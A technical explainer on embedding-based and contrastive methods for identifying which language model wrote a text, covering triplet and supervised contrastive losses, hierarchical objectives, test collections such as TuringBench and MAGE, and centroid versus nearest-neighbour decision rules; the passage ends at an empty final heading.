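# Contrastive and embedding-based methods for identifying which language model wrote a text

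## The attribution task, text embeddings and the test collections

Embedding-based attribution methods identify which language model wrote a text by turning texts into lists of numbers and comparing the lists. A language model is a neural network that generates text piece by piece, predicting each piece from those before it; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Researchers train a second, usually much smaller network, called an encoder, to give texts by the same model similar lists of numbers (embeddings) and texts by different models dissimilar ones. They then attribute an unknown text to the model whose known texts have the most similar embeddings. This training technique, contrastive learning, came from computer vision, and researchers began applying it to machine-written text in about 2023. The open question is how accurate the methods remain when the subject matter is new or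 a developer has released a new version of its model.

### Attribution and its neighbours

Attribution means deciding which of several sources wrote a text. *Is Contrasting All You Need?* (La Cava, Costa and Tagarelli, 2024) starts from a collection of texts, each with one of at least two labels for who or what wrote it. The task is to train a model on this collection to predict the label of a text of unknown origin. With only two labels, human and AI, the task is detection, which many papers call the "Turing Test". Attribution gives each AI source its own label and usually adds a single label for all human writers, since the aim is not to identify individual people.

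A "source" can be an exact model, a version, a family such as GPT or Claude, or the laboratory behind it. The choice greatly affects the difficulty of the task, since telling two sizes of GPT-2 apart is a different problem from telling GPT from Claude. Most work is closed-set, meaning the true source is always on the list of candidates. A closed-set method must pick from that list, so it always misattributes text from a source that isn't on it.

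*Authorship Attribution for Neural Text Generation* (Uchendu, Le and colleagues, 2020) had earlier split the subject into three questions: whether one generator wrote both of two texts, whether a human or a machine wrote a text, and which of several candidate generators wrote it. The first question later drew the least attention, but it comes closest to what an embedding method computes, because an encoder gives a similarity for any two texts, including texts from sources it wasn't trained on.

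Watermarking also identifies machine text, using a signal that the model's operator adds during generation. In one well-known scheme, the software divides the vocabulary into groups before each word and favours one group. Anyone who knows the rule can later check for the mark by counting how often the favoured words appear. This works only if the operator takes part, and someone running a freely downloadable model can leave the mark out. Attribution from the text alone doesn't need the operator's cooperation because it relies on unplanned patterns in the model's wording.

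The phrase "source attribution" has a second meaning. In *TRACE*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024) use it to mean finding the training documents that contributed to a language model's answer, so the "source" is a book or a news site. They distinguish this from membership inference, which tests whether a given document was in the training data. Like the methods described here, TRACE uses contrastive training and nearest neighbours, but its labels identify data providers rather than writers of text.

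An investigator who knows which model wrote a false news story knows which company to approach. Schools and universities want attribution for cases of academic misconduct, and questions of copyright and legal responsibility may also depend on where a text came from. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also lists cyberattacks and distillation, the practice of training one model on another model's outputs. A distilled model may keep some of its teacher's writing style, in which case attribution could identify the teacher. For most of these purposes, it is enough to identify the model's family or company rather than its exact version.

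### From a text to a vector

An encoder is a transformer, the kind of neural network that underlies language models, but it outputs a vector (an ordered list of numbers) instead of text. A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. Each token has an entry in a fixed vocabulary, and the encoder looks up a starting vector for it. The starting vector for the word "bank" is the same in every text.

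The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the smaller standard encoders. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every token's vector with a weighted mixture of the other tokens' vectors, giving more weight to the more relevant tokens. After the last layer, "bank" has a different vector next to "river" than next to "loan". A text of n tokens produces a table of n vectors with f numbers each, where f is 768 in the common base-sized models.

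The last step is pooling, which reduces the table to a single vector. La Cava and colleagues use the usual method, averaging the n token vectors. The result is the text's embedding, which has f numbers whatever the text's length, so any two texts can be compared. Wang and colleagues point out that averaging plain word vectors often gives embeddings with little semantic depth. Here the transformer has already added context to every vector before the averaging, so the embedding keeps some information about order and phrasing.

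Encoders have a maximum input length. BERT, a widely used encoder that Google published in 2018, takes up to 512 tokens, and any text beyond that is lost. In *OpenTuringBench*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2025) switched to Longformer, a transformer for long documents, because their news articles exceeded that limit.

To compare two embeddings a and b, most of these methods use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

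cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator multiplies their lengths, where the length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The value runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite directions).

For example, suppose f = 2 and text A has three tokens whose vectors after the last layer are (2, 5), (4, 3) and (3, 4). A's embedding is their average, (3, 4). Suppose also that text B has the embedding (4, 3) and text C has (4, −3). All three embeddings have length 5, so the cosine similarity of any two is their dot product divided by 25. It is (3×4 + 4×3)/25 = 0.96 for A and B, and (3×4 − 4×3)/25 = 0 for A and C. If similar embeddings indicate a shared source, A and B probably have the same source and C has another. Doubling every number in A's embedding would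 not change these similarities, because cosine similarity depends only on direction.

Whether nearby embeddings indicate shared authorship depends on how the encoder was trained. Encoders are usually pretrained on general text, for instance by filling in blanked-out words, and their embeddings then mostly reflect a text's topic. Two articles on the same football match lie close together even if different models wrote them. Further training on texts with known sources has to rearrange the embeddings so that texts from the same model lie close together.

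### The baseline: a classifier trained with cross-entropy

The standard way to use source labels is to add a classification layer on top of the encoder, without comparing texts with each other. The layer has a set of weights for every source on the list, and it multiplies the embedding by each set to produce one score per source. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three sources become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

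Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true source, averaged over the training texts. If the true source in the example is the one with 0.67, the loss is about 0.41. If it is the one with 0.09, the loss is about 2.41. Confident mistakes cost the most. After each batch of texts the training procedure adjusts the weights of the top layer, and normally those of the encoder too, in the direction that lowers the loss. For detection there are only two outcomes, and the formula, as Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DeTeCtive*, write it, is

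L = −(1/N) Σ [x log p + (1 − x) log(1 − p)]

where N is the number of texts, x is 1 for a human text and 0 for an AI text, and p is the probability the classifier assigns to "human".

The baseline's cross-entropy loss rewards a high score for the correct source but does not constrain how texts from the same source are arranged relative to each other. They can be widely scattered as long as they fall on the correct side of the boundary. The list of sources is also fixed when training begins, so adding a new model requires a new set of weights. La Cava and colleagues give the need to retrain for every new generator as a main reason for using similarity instead.

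### How to score a method

Accuracy is the share of texts that get the right label. The same accuracy means different things on different collections, because a method that guesses at random among equally common sources is right 5% of the time with twenty sources and 20% of the time with five. Accuracy can also make a method look better than it is when the classes are of unequal size. In a set where 71% of the texts are AI-written, a detector that labels every text as AI has an accuracy of 71% without distinguishing AI text from human text.

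Guo and colleagues therefore evaluate detection by average recall, the mean of the recall on human texts and the recall on AI texts. Recall is the share of a class that the method finds. A detector that labels every text as AI scores (0% + 100%) / 2 = 50%.

The F1 score combines recall with precision, the share of texts given a label that are labeled correctly. Suppose a collection includes 100 texts by Claude, and a method labels 120 texts "Claude", 90 of them correctly. Its precision for Claude is 90/120 = 0.75 and its recall is 90/100 = 0.90. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / (0.75 + 0.90), or about 0.82. Each source gets its own F1, and papers average these scores differently. Ko and colleagues count every source equally (macro-F1), while La Cava and Tagarelli weight each source by its number of texts. The two averages are equal when every source has the same number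 of texts. Otherwise, the weighted average can hide poor results on a small source.

Detection papers often also report AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly drawn AI text a higher "AI" score than a randomly drawn human text. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC does not depend on the score threshold that separates the two classes, so a detector with a high AUROC can still mislabel many human texts.

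All these scores depend on the test texts. In-distribution tests use new texts from the same domains and models as the training set. Out-of-distribution tests use something absent from the training set: another kind of text (domain shift), a later version of a known model (version shift), or a model outside the list of candidates. In detection, "AI" is still the correct label for text from an unknown model, but in attribution no label is correct unless the labels stand for model families and the unknown model belongs to one of them.

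### Four test collections

Most of the published results rest on four collections. The earliest is *TURINGBENCH* (Uchendu, Ma and colleagues, 2021), which followed a 2020 paper by Uchendu and colleagues. *MAGE* (Li and colleagues, 2023) presents the collection that DeTeCtive and other papers call "Deepfake". OpenTuringBench and MAABench (the collection in *Who's Behind the Text?*) are more recent.

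| Collection | Built by | Sources | Domains | Size (texts) | Held out from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuringBench (2021) | Uchendu and colleagues | 19 generators and humans | News | 200,000; 168,612 after cleaning | No domain or model |
| MAGE, or Deepfake (2023) | Li and colleagues | 27 models in 7 sets, and humans | 10, including reviews, stories, news and science | 448,459 | Each model set in turn; each domain in turn; GPT-4 on four new datasets |
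| OpenTuringBench (2025) | La Cava and Tagarelli | 7 open models and humans | News | 543,091, of which 331,408 in the main collection | Essays; the model Yi-1.5 |
| MAABench (October 2026) | Ko and colleagues | 5 families with 4 versions each; human texts for detection | 6 | 228,520 AI and 35,443 human | Patents and Stack Exchange; three later versions per family |

For TuringBench, researchers took 10,000 news articles, mostly on politics, from outlets such as CNN and the Washington Post, and gave each headline to 19 generators. These ranged from GPT-1 to GPT-3, included five variants of GPT-2, and were all older than ChatGPT. The researchers put the original article and its 19 generated versions into the same split (training, validation or test), so that no method is tested on a story it saw in training. Apart from having different headlines, the test set closely resembles the training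 set, so a high score on TuringBench is no evidence of how a method performs on other subjects or newer models.

MAGE is much more varied. Its human texts come from Reddit debates, Yelp reviews, Wikipedia paragraphs, scientific abstracts and other existing datasets. The 27 models, which Li and colleagues group into seven sets by origin, range from an OPT model with 125 million parameters to GPT-3.5. Most of the AI texts continue the first 30 words of a human text. The OpenAI models also wrote from a topic alone, or from a topic and a note on where the text should appear, such as BBC News.

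To test detectors under distribution shift, Li and colleagues train on six of the seven model sets and test on the one left out, repeating this for each set. They do the same for the ten domains. A further test changes both the model and the domain, with GPT-4 writing news, dialogues, medical answers and film reviews. It contains 762 human and 800 GPT-4 texts, according to *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025). Li and colleagues designed the collection for detection, but it records which model wrote each text, so it can also be used to train an encoder on finer labels.

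OpenTuringBench tests attribution among models that anyone can download: Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5, Mistral, Phi-3, NeuralChat and SOLAR, in versions of roughly 4 to 11 billion parameters. Each model wrote news articles from HuffPost headlines dating from 2012 to 2022, early enough that the original articles can safely be assumed to be human-written. Several extra test sets keep the news domain and the list of sources but change how the texts are generated. In one, the models run at a higher temperature, the setting that controls how random their word choice is. In others, versions of Llama and Qwen with about 70 billion parameters replace the smaller ones, the models rewrite their own articles, or they revise and continue human ones.

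The two out-of-distribution sets are smaller. One has 6,573 essays by the seven known models. The other has 8,193 texts, some written by humans and the rest by Yi-1.5, which was not among the training models. Yi-1.5 builds on the Llama architecture, so La Cava and Tagarelli expected a good method to place it nearest to Llama. That is a reasonable guess about resemblance, but Llama is hardly a correct label in the way that the labels in the other test sets are.

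MAABench avoids this difficulty by labelling each text with its model family. Training uses one version from each family: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3 70B and a Mistral Small model from January 2025. The version-shift test replaces each with three later releases. For example, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 replace GPT-5, and the label "GPT" remains correct for all of them. All five families receive the same prompt for each item, with a target of 90 to 220 words, and Ko and colleagues keep an item only if every family produces a usable text.

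The training data covers news, Wikipedia articles, research abstracts and product reviews. Patents and questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, appear only in the domain-shift test and in a joint test that changes both domain and version. Ko and colleagues also changed the prompts for these two domains, telling the model to write as a patent specialist or as a member of an online community. Any loss of accuracy on these domains could therefore come from the new subject matter, the new prompts or both.

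## Contrastive objectives: which texts are pulled together and which pushed apart

A contrastive objective sets a target for the distances between texts, which the cross-entropy baseline does not. During training, each text in turn serves as the anchor, the text that others are compared with. A positive is a text that should lie near the anchor, normally another text by the same source, and a negative is one that should lie far from it. The source labels determine which texts are positives and which are negatives, so contrastive training needs the same kind of labelled collection as a classifier. The published objectives differ in how many texts they compare at once and in whether they weight all negatives equally.

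### The triplet loss

WhosAI, the method of La Cava and colleagues, compares three texts at a time. An anchor, a positive and a negative pass through the same encoder, and the loss depends on two distances, anchor to positive and anchor to negative. The distance d is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so it runs from 0 to 2. If a, p and n are the three embeddings, the triplet loss is

L = Σ max(d(a, p) − d(a, n) + λ, 0)

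The sum runs over all triplets in use, and λ is a positive number called the margin.

Suppose the positive lies at distance 0.30 from the anchor, the negative at 0.35, and the margin is 0.1. The loss is 0.30 − 0.35 + 0.1 = 0.05, because the negative is farther away than the positive by only 0.05, which is less than the margin. Training therefore changes the encoder's weights to bring the positive closer to the anchor or move the negative farther away. Once the gap reaches 0.1, the loss is 0 and this triplet no longer affects the weights.

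The margin also rules out a useless solution in which the encoder gives every text the same embedding. Both distances would then be 0, so without a margin the loss would be 0 on every triplet. With a margin of 0.1, it would be 0.1.

La Cava and Tagarelli kept this loss for OTBDetector, the Longformer-based attribution method they published with OpenTuringBench. Neither method has a term for how sources are related, so if the anchor is a GPT-2 text, a text by another size of GPT-2 and a text by a human are both negatives.

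### Choosing triplets and raising the margin

TuringBench has more than 100,000 training texts by 20 sources, so a single anchor can form hundreds of millions of triplets. Most of them stop being useful early in training, because the negative is already far enough away and the loss is 0. La Cava and colleagues add that a list of triplets drawn up in advance goes stale, since every update of the weights moves the embeddings. WhosAI therefore selects its pairs during training, from the current embeddings, by a rule that comes from an earlier method, the multi-similarity miner. A negative n stays in if

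d(a, n) < max d(a, p) + ε

and a positive p stays in if

d(a, p) > min d(a, n) − ε

where ε is a small tolerance. In words, the rule keeps negatives that are nearer than the farthest positive, and positives that are farther than the nearest negative, give or take ε.

For example, an anchor might have positives at distances of 0.20 and 0.40 and negatives at 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90, with ε set to 0.1. The rule keeps negatives closer than 0.40 + 0.1 = 0.50, which leaves only the one at 0.35, and positives farther than 0.35 − 0.1 = 0.25, which leaves only the one at 0.40. With a margin of 0.1, the remaining triplet has a loss of 0.40 − 0.35 + 0.1 = 0.15. The other five possible triplets have a loss of 0, so they would not have changed the encoder.

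The second refinement is a margin that grows. A large margin at the start produces very large weight updates while the embeddings are still disordered, and a small margin at the end leaves little to correct. WhosAI starts at 0.1 and raises the margin by 0.025 every 750 steps of a 30,000-step run:

λ(t) = 0.1 + 0.025 × ⌊t / 750⌋

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. (The printed formula has "t mod 750" in place of the division. That must be a mistake, because it would make the margin reach almost 19, though distances only go up to 2. The version here fits the surrounding description.) By the end the margin is just under 1.1, so a positive at distance 0.05 needs its negatives beyond about 1.1, which means a cosine similarity below zero.

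La Cava and colleagues tested these refinements with ablations, experiments that remove parts of a method to see what each contributes. For attribution among all 20 TuringBench sources, the plain triplet loss gave an F1 score of 0.763, the growing margin alone gave 0.761, and margin and mining together gave 0.779. They credit both techniques, but judging by these scores, the gain probably came from mining. In detection, every variant scored at least 0.996, which left almost no room for improvement. They also tried deleting random tokens or short spans from the training texts, a common way of making encoders more robust. This changed attribution F1 by at most 0.005, usually for the worse, and they suspect that some of the deleted tokens were ones that helped identify the generator. The choice of source labels had a far larger effect than any of these changes.

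### The supervised contrastive loss

A triplet sets the anchor against one negative. The supervised contrastive loss sets it against every other text in the batch, the small group of texts that the encoder processes together before each weight update. Ai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Whodunit?*, added this loss to ordinary cross-entropy training and named the combination Contra-X. For an anchor i the contrastive part is

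L_i = −log [ Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) / Σ_k exp(s_ik / τ) ]

Here s is the cosine similarity between two embeddings, j runs over the positives, and k runs over positives and negatives together. The constant τ is called the temperature, but it is unrelated to the temperature setting used in text generation. The fraction is a softmax, so the loss is low when the positives account for nearly all of the sum over k.

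Suppose the anchor has one positive at similarity 0.8 and two negatives at 0.6 and 0.1, and τ is 0.1, as in Contra-X. The three terms are exp(8) ≈ 2,981, exp(6) ≈ 403 and exp(1) ≈ 3. The fraction is 2,981 / 3,387 ≈ 0.88, and the loss is about 0.13.

With a margin of 0.1, the triplet loss would already be 0 in this case, since the positive is at distance 0.2 and the negatives are at 0.4 and 0.9. The supervised contrastive loss never reaches 0 while there are negatives, so every text keeps some influence. However, the negative with similarity 0.6 supplies more than 99% of the negatives' share of the sum, whereas with τ = 1 it would supply about 62%. A low temperature thus has much the same effect as mining, because it concentrates training on the negatives that the encoder currently confuses with the anchor.

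The formula as printed does not exclude the anchor's similarity to itself, which is always 1. Including it would cut the loss in the example to about 0.016 without adding information, and implementations of this kind of loss normally leave it out. Without it, each anchor needs at least one positive in its batch. Contra-X used batches of 24 texts. If those were drawn at random from TuringBench's 20 sources, about three in ten anchors would have had no positive.

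The full Contra-X loss is the sum of the cross-entropy and contrastive losses, weighted equally. A classifier on top of the encoder still predicts who wrote a text, so the contrastive loss only affects how the embeddings are arranged.

Ai and colleagues tested the method mostly on human authors. They took the 10 and the 50 most prolific writers from a collection of blogs, and 62 film reviewers from the website IMDb, and trained two encoders with and without the contrastive term: BERT and the more recent DeBERTa. TuringBench served as the test on machine authors. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

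| Test set | BERT | BERT with contrastive term | DeBERTa | DeBERTa with contrastive term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bloggers | 60.4 | 66.3 | 69.1 | 69.7 |
| 50 bloggers | 55.2 | 62.0 | 64.7 | 68.4 |
| 62 film reviewers | 97.2 | 97.9 | 98.1 | 98.2 |
| TuringBench | 79.46 | 80.59 | 82.00 | 82.53 |

The contrastive term helped in all eight comparisons, by up to 6.8 points on bloggers but by only 1.13 and 0.53 points on the machine texts. Ai and colleagues tried to explain the difference by topic. The gain was largest for the 50 bloggers, whose topics were most alike, and smallest for the TuringBench sources, whose topics were least alike. The low topic similarity in TuringBench is surprising, because all the generators received the same headlines. Some of those early models evidently could not keep to one subject. The explanation remains a guess, because it rests on only three collections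 and similarity of wording showed the opposite pattern.

Ai and colleagues found that, for pairs of bloggers with very similar writing, the contrastive version usually got better at recognising one blogger and worse at recognising the other. For one such pair, combined accuracy rose from 23.1% to 33.6%, but the model attributed one blogger's texts to the other more often than before. The two had written similar numbers of texts, so data imbalance does not explain this. Across all authors, accuracy varied more from author to author wherever the average gain was large. A method's overall accuracy can therefore rise even when it recognises some sources less well.

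### Ordering the negatives by kinship

Both losses so far treat every other source as equally foreign. DeTeCtive, the 2024 method of Guo and colleagues, replaces this with an order. They regard each language model as an author with its own style, and argue that models from one company resemble each other because they share designs, training strategies and data. Models from different companies share less, but still more than any of them shares with human writers. For a text by some AI model, the similarities should therefore rank as follows:

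same model > same company > any AI > human

Guo and colleagues give each AI text three labels, for the exact model, the model series (their stand-in for the company) and the fact that an AI wrote it. They split the ranking into three separate contrastive problems, one for each ">" sign. For example, a batch of six texts might contain two by model A1, one by A2 from the same company, one by B1 from another company, and two by humans. If one of the A1 texts is the anchor, its similarity might be 0.8 to the other A1 text, 0.7 to the A2 text, 0.4 to the B1 text and 0.1 to each human text.

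| Level | Positives | Negatives | Loss at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | the other A1 text | A2, B1, both human texts | 0.328 |
| Same company | A2 | B1, both human texts | 0.053 |
| Any AI | B1 | both human texts | 0.095 |

The A2 text is a negative at the first level and a positive at the second. The first level pushes it away from the anchor more strongly than any other negative, because it lies almost as close to the anchor as the other A1 text does. The second level pulls it back toward the anchor, closer than the B1 and human texts. The two forces balance when the A2 text sits between the A1 texts and everything else, as the ranking requires. The B1 text is treated the same way one level later, so it settles between the A2 text and the human texts.

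A human anchor has a single level, with the other human text as its positive and all four AI texts as negatives. Guo and colleagues do not separate human authors from each other. Each of the three AI levels has weight 1, and the human level has weight 3 to balance the two sides.

At every level the loss has the form

L_q = −log [ exp(m / τ) / ( exp(m / τ) + Σ_k exp(s_qk / τ) ) ]

where q is the anchor, m is the average similarity between q and its positives, and k runs over the negatives. Contra-X adds up the exponentials of the positives, while DeTeCtive averages their similarities first, and the results can be far apart. Suppose an anchor has one positive at 0.9, another at 0.1 and a negative at 0.6, with τ = 0.1. The Contra-X formula gives a loss of about 0.05, because the near positive dominates the sum and the stray one hardly matters. DeTeCtive's formula works with the average, 0.5,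 which is below the negative's 0.6, and gives a loss of about 1.31. Averaging thus keeps up the pressure until all texts by a source lie close together.

Guo and colleagues add the contrastive loss to the cross-entropy loss of a small classifier that labels each text as human or AI. They freeze the encoder's token embedding table and train everything else. For the encoder, they mostly use a version of RoBERTa (a close relative of BERT) that had already been trained contrastively to compare sentences.

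### What the levels contributed

Guo and colleagues tested the parts of the loss on the MAGE collection, using the split whose training and test texts both mix all its domains and models. The task was detection, so the scores show how well fine-grained training works for the coarser task of telling human from machine text. They did not run this test for attribution.

| Loss | Recall on human texts | Recall on AI texts | Average recall |
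|---|---|---|---|
| Full loss | 95.36 | 96.94 | 96.15 |
| Plain contrastive loss (human against AI only) plus cross-entropy | 91.93 | 96.51 | 94.22 |
| Without the cross-entropy term | 93.03 | 96.99 | 95.01 |
| Without the same-model level | 93.89 | 96.61 | 95.25 |
| Without the same-company level | 92.85 | 97.03 | 94.94 |
| Without the any-AI level | 92.89 | 96.86 | 94.88 |

Using the plain contrastive loss, which puts all AI texts in one group, lowers average recall by 1.93 points. Removing a single level lowers it by 0.90 to 1.27 points, and removing the cross-entropy term lowers it by 1.14. These differences are modest, and the same-model level, which is closest to attribution, has the least effect on this task.

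Nearly all of the benefit is on human texts. Recall on AI texts varies by only about half a point across the losses, but the share of human texts wrongly labeled as AI falls from 8.07% with the plain loss to 4.64% with the full one. A plausible reason is that a single AI group has to cover texts by all 27 models, and such a broad group can easily overlap with some human writing.

The company that made a model is only a rough guide to which other models write like it. The middle label comes from MAGE's model sets, which separate LLaMA from OPT although Meta made both. They also group T0, a model built on Google's T5, with BLOOM, and put Google's own T5 descendants, the FLAN-T5 models, in another set. The same-company level therefore pulls T0 texts towards BLOOM texts and pushes them away from FLAN-T5 texts.

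He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DETree*, replaced the fixed order with one that they derive from the texts. Two of DeTeCtive's main authors worked on this successor. It takes four steps:

1. Train an encoder with a supervised contrastive loss that treats every category of text as a separate group.
2. Compute the centroid of each category (the average embedding of its texts) and the similarity of every pair of centroids.
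3. Merge the most similar categories step by step into a tree, then regroup the branches where that gives cleaner clusters.
4. Train the encoder again with one contrastive loss per level of the tree. At each level the positives are the categories that join the anchor's branch at that point, and the negatives are those that join only higher up.

Each level of the tree uses DeTeCtive's formula, but the number of levels depends on the data. The tree covers 1,204 categories, including human texts that an AI polished and AI texts that another AI paraphrased. A batch of 64 texts cannot include all of them, so He and colleagues give each category a trainable vector that represents it when a batch has none of its texts.

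In the resulting tree, FLAN-T5 was next to T0, which matches their common descent from T5 even though their company labels differ. LLaMA was next to GLM-130B, which comes from a different developer. He and colleagues tentatively attribute this to similar training data. Models from different test collections also formed separate branches, so the tree partly reflects how the researchers who built each collection prompted the models and gathered the texts.

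Average recall over four detection test sets was 97.88 with the tree and 96.50 with the flat loss of step 1 on the same data. The benefit depends on where the tree places texts of mixed human and AI origin, which He et al. had to decide in advance. They could group these texts with the AI texts, with the human texts or on their own. Grouping them with the AI texts worked best, and the worst of the three choices scored 96.17, slightly below training with no tree.

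The choice between a flat and a layered objective has made little difference on newer models so far. Ko and colleagues trained a method of each kind on MAABench in 2026. Under training conditions, the layered method, DeTeCtive, attributed 99.51% of texts correctly, and the flat one, OTBDetector, 99.50%. Both fell to about 70% on later versions of the same model families. The comparison is not quite fair to DeTeCtive, because MAABench's training set has only one version per family, so the same-company level has no texts from sibling models to pull together.

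### The embedding space before and after training

Guo and colleagues scored a pretrained encoder on MAGE before and after DeTeCtive's training, each time labeling new texts by their most similar stored texts. Average recall rose from 66.44 to 96.15. They repeated this with eleven encoders of different designs and sizes, whose scores ranged from 63.59 to 77.91 before DeTeCtive's training and from 93.95 to 96.53 after it. RoBERTa started with the highest score (77.91) but ended up in the middle, and the final ranking had little to do with the starting one.

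Researchers also draw the space, usually with UMAP, an algorithm that maps long vectors onto two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. In Guo and colleagues' maps, the sources are mixed together in the pretrained embeddings and form separate clusters after training. La Cava and colleagues found the same contrast with human and AI texts in TuringBench. They also mapped the sources with SBERT, an encoder trained contrastively to capture similarity of meaning. Its clusters were looser and closer together than WhosAI's, so contrastive training alone is not enough, and the pairs have to come from source labels. Guo and colleagues' neatest maps of model families and individual models use a supervised mode of UMAP, which receives the labels. Those maps are weak evidence because the labels help form the clusters.

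La Cava and Tagarelli report that OTBDetector's embeddings have an average cosine similarity of 0.975 for texts from the same source and −0.128 for texts from different sources. The same encoder design, trained only to separate human from AI text, scores 0.960 and −0.824. Most of the gap between −0.128 and −0.824 is due to geometry, because two directions can be exactly opposite, with a cosine of −1, but the average cosine between pairs of K directions cannot fall below −1/(K − 1). OpenTuringBench has eight sources, counting humans as one, so the lowest possible average is −1/7, or about −0.14, which OTBDetector nearly reaches.

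These averages come from texts that resemble the training data, and they can hide pairs of sources that training failed to separate. On the full set of TuringBench sources, WhosAI gave different sizes of the same model practically identical centroids, with a cosine similarity of 1, although the triplet loss had treated them as negatives throughout. He and colleagues also found that related categories still clustered together after their flat first round of training, and they started their tree from this result. The similarity between related models that DeTeCtive builds into its loss therefore seems to exist in the texts as well, at least for closely related models.

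The trained embeddings also still reflect subject matter. In He and colleagues' map of a test collection not used in training, human texts from different domains form separate clusters, although the objective treated all human texts as a single group. Contrastive losses allow this because they compare an anchor's positives with its negatives, so two groups of human texts can stay some distance apart as long as both are farther from the AI texts than from each other.

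## How a distance between texts becomes a verdict on the source

A trained encoder gives distances between texts, but attribution also needs a decision rule that turns those distances into the name of a source. Published methods compare a new text with the average embedding of each source's texts, with the most similar stored texts, or with one other text. These rules agree on a text deep inside one source's group, but they can disagree when groups overlap or when one source's texts split into several groups by subject.

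### Nearest centroid

WhosAI and OTBDetector compare a new text with averages. After training, the encoder embeds every known text once, and the method computes a centroid for each source k:

c_k = (1 / |D_k|) Σ h_i

Here D_k is the set of known texts by source k, and the sum runs over their embeddings h_i. A new text with embedding h goes to the source whose centroid is nearest:

k* = argmin_k d(h, c_k)

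OTBDetector has eight sources, so comparing a text with each source's centroid takes eight comparisons, although the centroids summarise more than 264,000 training texts. Representing each source by a single point works well if the source's texts form one compact group, but if they form two, the centroid lies between them, possibly far from any actual text.

### Nearest neighbours in a reference set

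DeTeCtive stores the embedding and label of each known text in a reference set instead of averaging the embeddings. It finds the k stored texts most similar to the new one and assigns the most common label among them. The reference set for the MAGE collection has about 332,000 entries, which the Faiss library can search quickly. Only nearby texts affect the result, so texts from one source can form several separate groups.

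Guo and colleagues compared this rule with the human-or-AI classifier that they train alongside the encoder. On MAGE, nearest neighbours reached an average recall of 96.15%, against 93.19% for the classifier. The whole gain came from human texts, where nearest neighbours mislabeled 4.64% as AI and the classifier mislabeled 11.01%. The classifier was slightly better on AI texts, with a recall of 97.39% against 96.94%. The task was to detect AI text, so the result does not show that nearest neighbours would also be better at naming the source.

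Guo and colleagues also changed the reference set without changing the encoder. They trained one encoder on MAGE's full mixture, then tested it on narrower parts of the collection, using only each part's training texts as the reference set. Average recall was between 96.11 and 99.77, compared with 93.51 to 96.60 for a Longformer classifier trained separately for each part. DeTeCtive's encoder had already trained on all these domains and models, so this test shows that a reference set can be specialised without retraining the encoder, but not that it can cover new material.

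No study here isolates the choice between centroids and neighbours for attribution. The closest comparison is the MAABench experiment of Ko and colleagues, in which DeTeCtive and OTBDetector scored within 0.4 points of each other in all four tests. The two methods also differ in their losses, which could have hidden an effect of the choice. Still, with about 30,000 training texts per source, the choice does not seem to matter much.

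### Comparing two texts

A method can also skip the list of sources and ask only whether two texts belong together. Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues, in *Contrastive siamese network for detecting AI-generated text across domains and models*, do this with a system called CLAID. It works as follows:

1. Pair the suspect text with an AI-written answer to the same prompt. If nobody knows the prompt, a language model reconstructs a plausible one from the text and then answers it.
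2. Run both texts through the same BERT encoder.
3. Measure the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the two embeddings.
4. Label the suspect text "AI" if the distance is below a threshold τ, and "human" otherwise.

Both texts answer the same prompt, so they have roughly the same topic, and a large distance between them should reflect differences in the writing. The drawback is that every check requires generating a new text.

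CLAID does not attribute texts to models. Its "similar" training pairs contain two AI answers, often by different models such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and its "dissimilar" pairs contain one human and one AI answer. The encoder therefore learns to put all AI texts close together. Attributing a text by comparing pairs would require training the encoder to treat only texts by the same model as similar, then comparing the text with an answer from each candidate model.

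Di Gisi and colleagues chose τ by trying values on validation texts and keeping the one with the best F1 score. They trained a separate encoder for each of three collections, and the best thresholds were far apart:

| Collection | Texts | Best τ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 | Answers to questions | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| DAIGT | Argumentative essays | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| OUTFOX | Student essays, with reconstructed prompts | 0.55 | 0.98 |

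A text at a distance of 0.30 would be classified as human on HC3 and DAIGT but as AI on OUTFOX. CLAID reached an accuracy of 0.85 on DAIGT when it was trained on HC3 and OUTFOX and kept the same threshold. This beat an ordinary BERT classifier (0.68) but was well below the 1.00 CLAID reached after training on DAIGT itself. The threshold and the embeddings may both contribute to this loss, but the experiment does not separate their effects.

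### One text, three answers

Suppose an unknown text has a similarity of 0.62 to the centroid of source A, 0.60 to that of B and 0.10 to that of C. Of its five nearest neighbours, three are by B and two by A. The nearest-centroid rule attributes the text to A, while the nearest-neighbour rule attributes it to B. A rule that requires a similarity of at least 0.70 to some centroid attributes it to none of them.

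A and B can swap ranks because a centroid does not show how a source's texts are spread out. Suppose half of B's known texts are news articles, with a similarity of 0.9 to the unknown text, and the other half are product reviews, with a similarity of 0.1, so the average is 0.5. If all embeddings have length 1 and the articles and reviews have a similarity of 0.38 to each other, B's centroid has a length of √((1 + 0.38) / 2) ≈ 0.83, and the unknown text's similarity to it is 0.5 / 0.83 ≈ 0.60. Here the neighbours give the better answer, because the unknown text is very close to B's news articles. If B's three texts were instead outliers in a region full of A's texts, the centroid would give the better answer. The three centroid similarities are the same in both cases, so choosing between the rules requires a test on texts of known source.

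The rejection also depends on which similarity the threshold applies to. The text's similarity to the centroid is below the threshold of 0.70, but its similarity to its nearest neighbour is about 0.9, which would pass.

### What a similarity score does not tell

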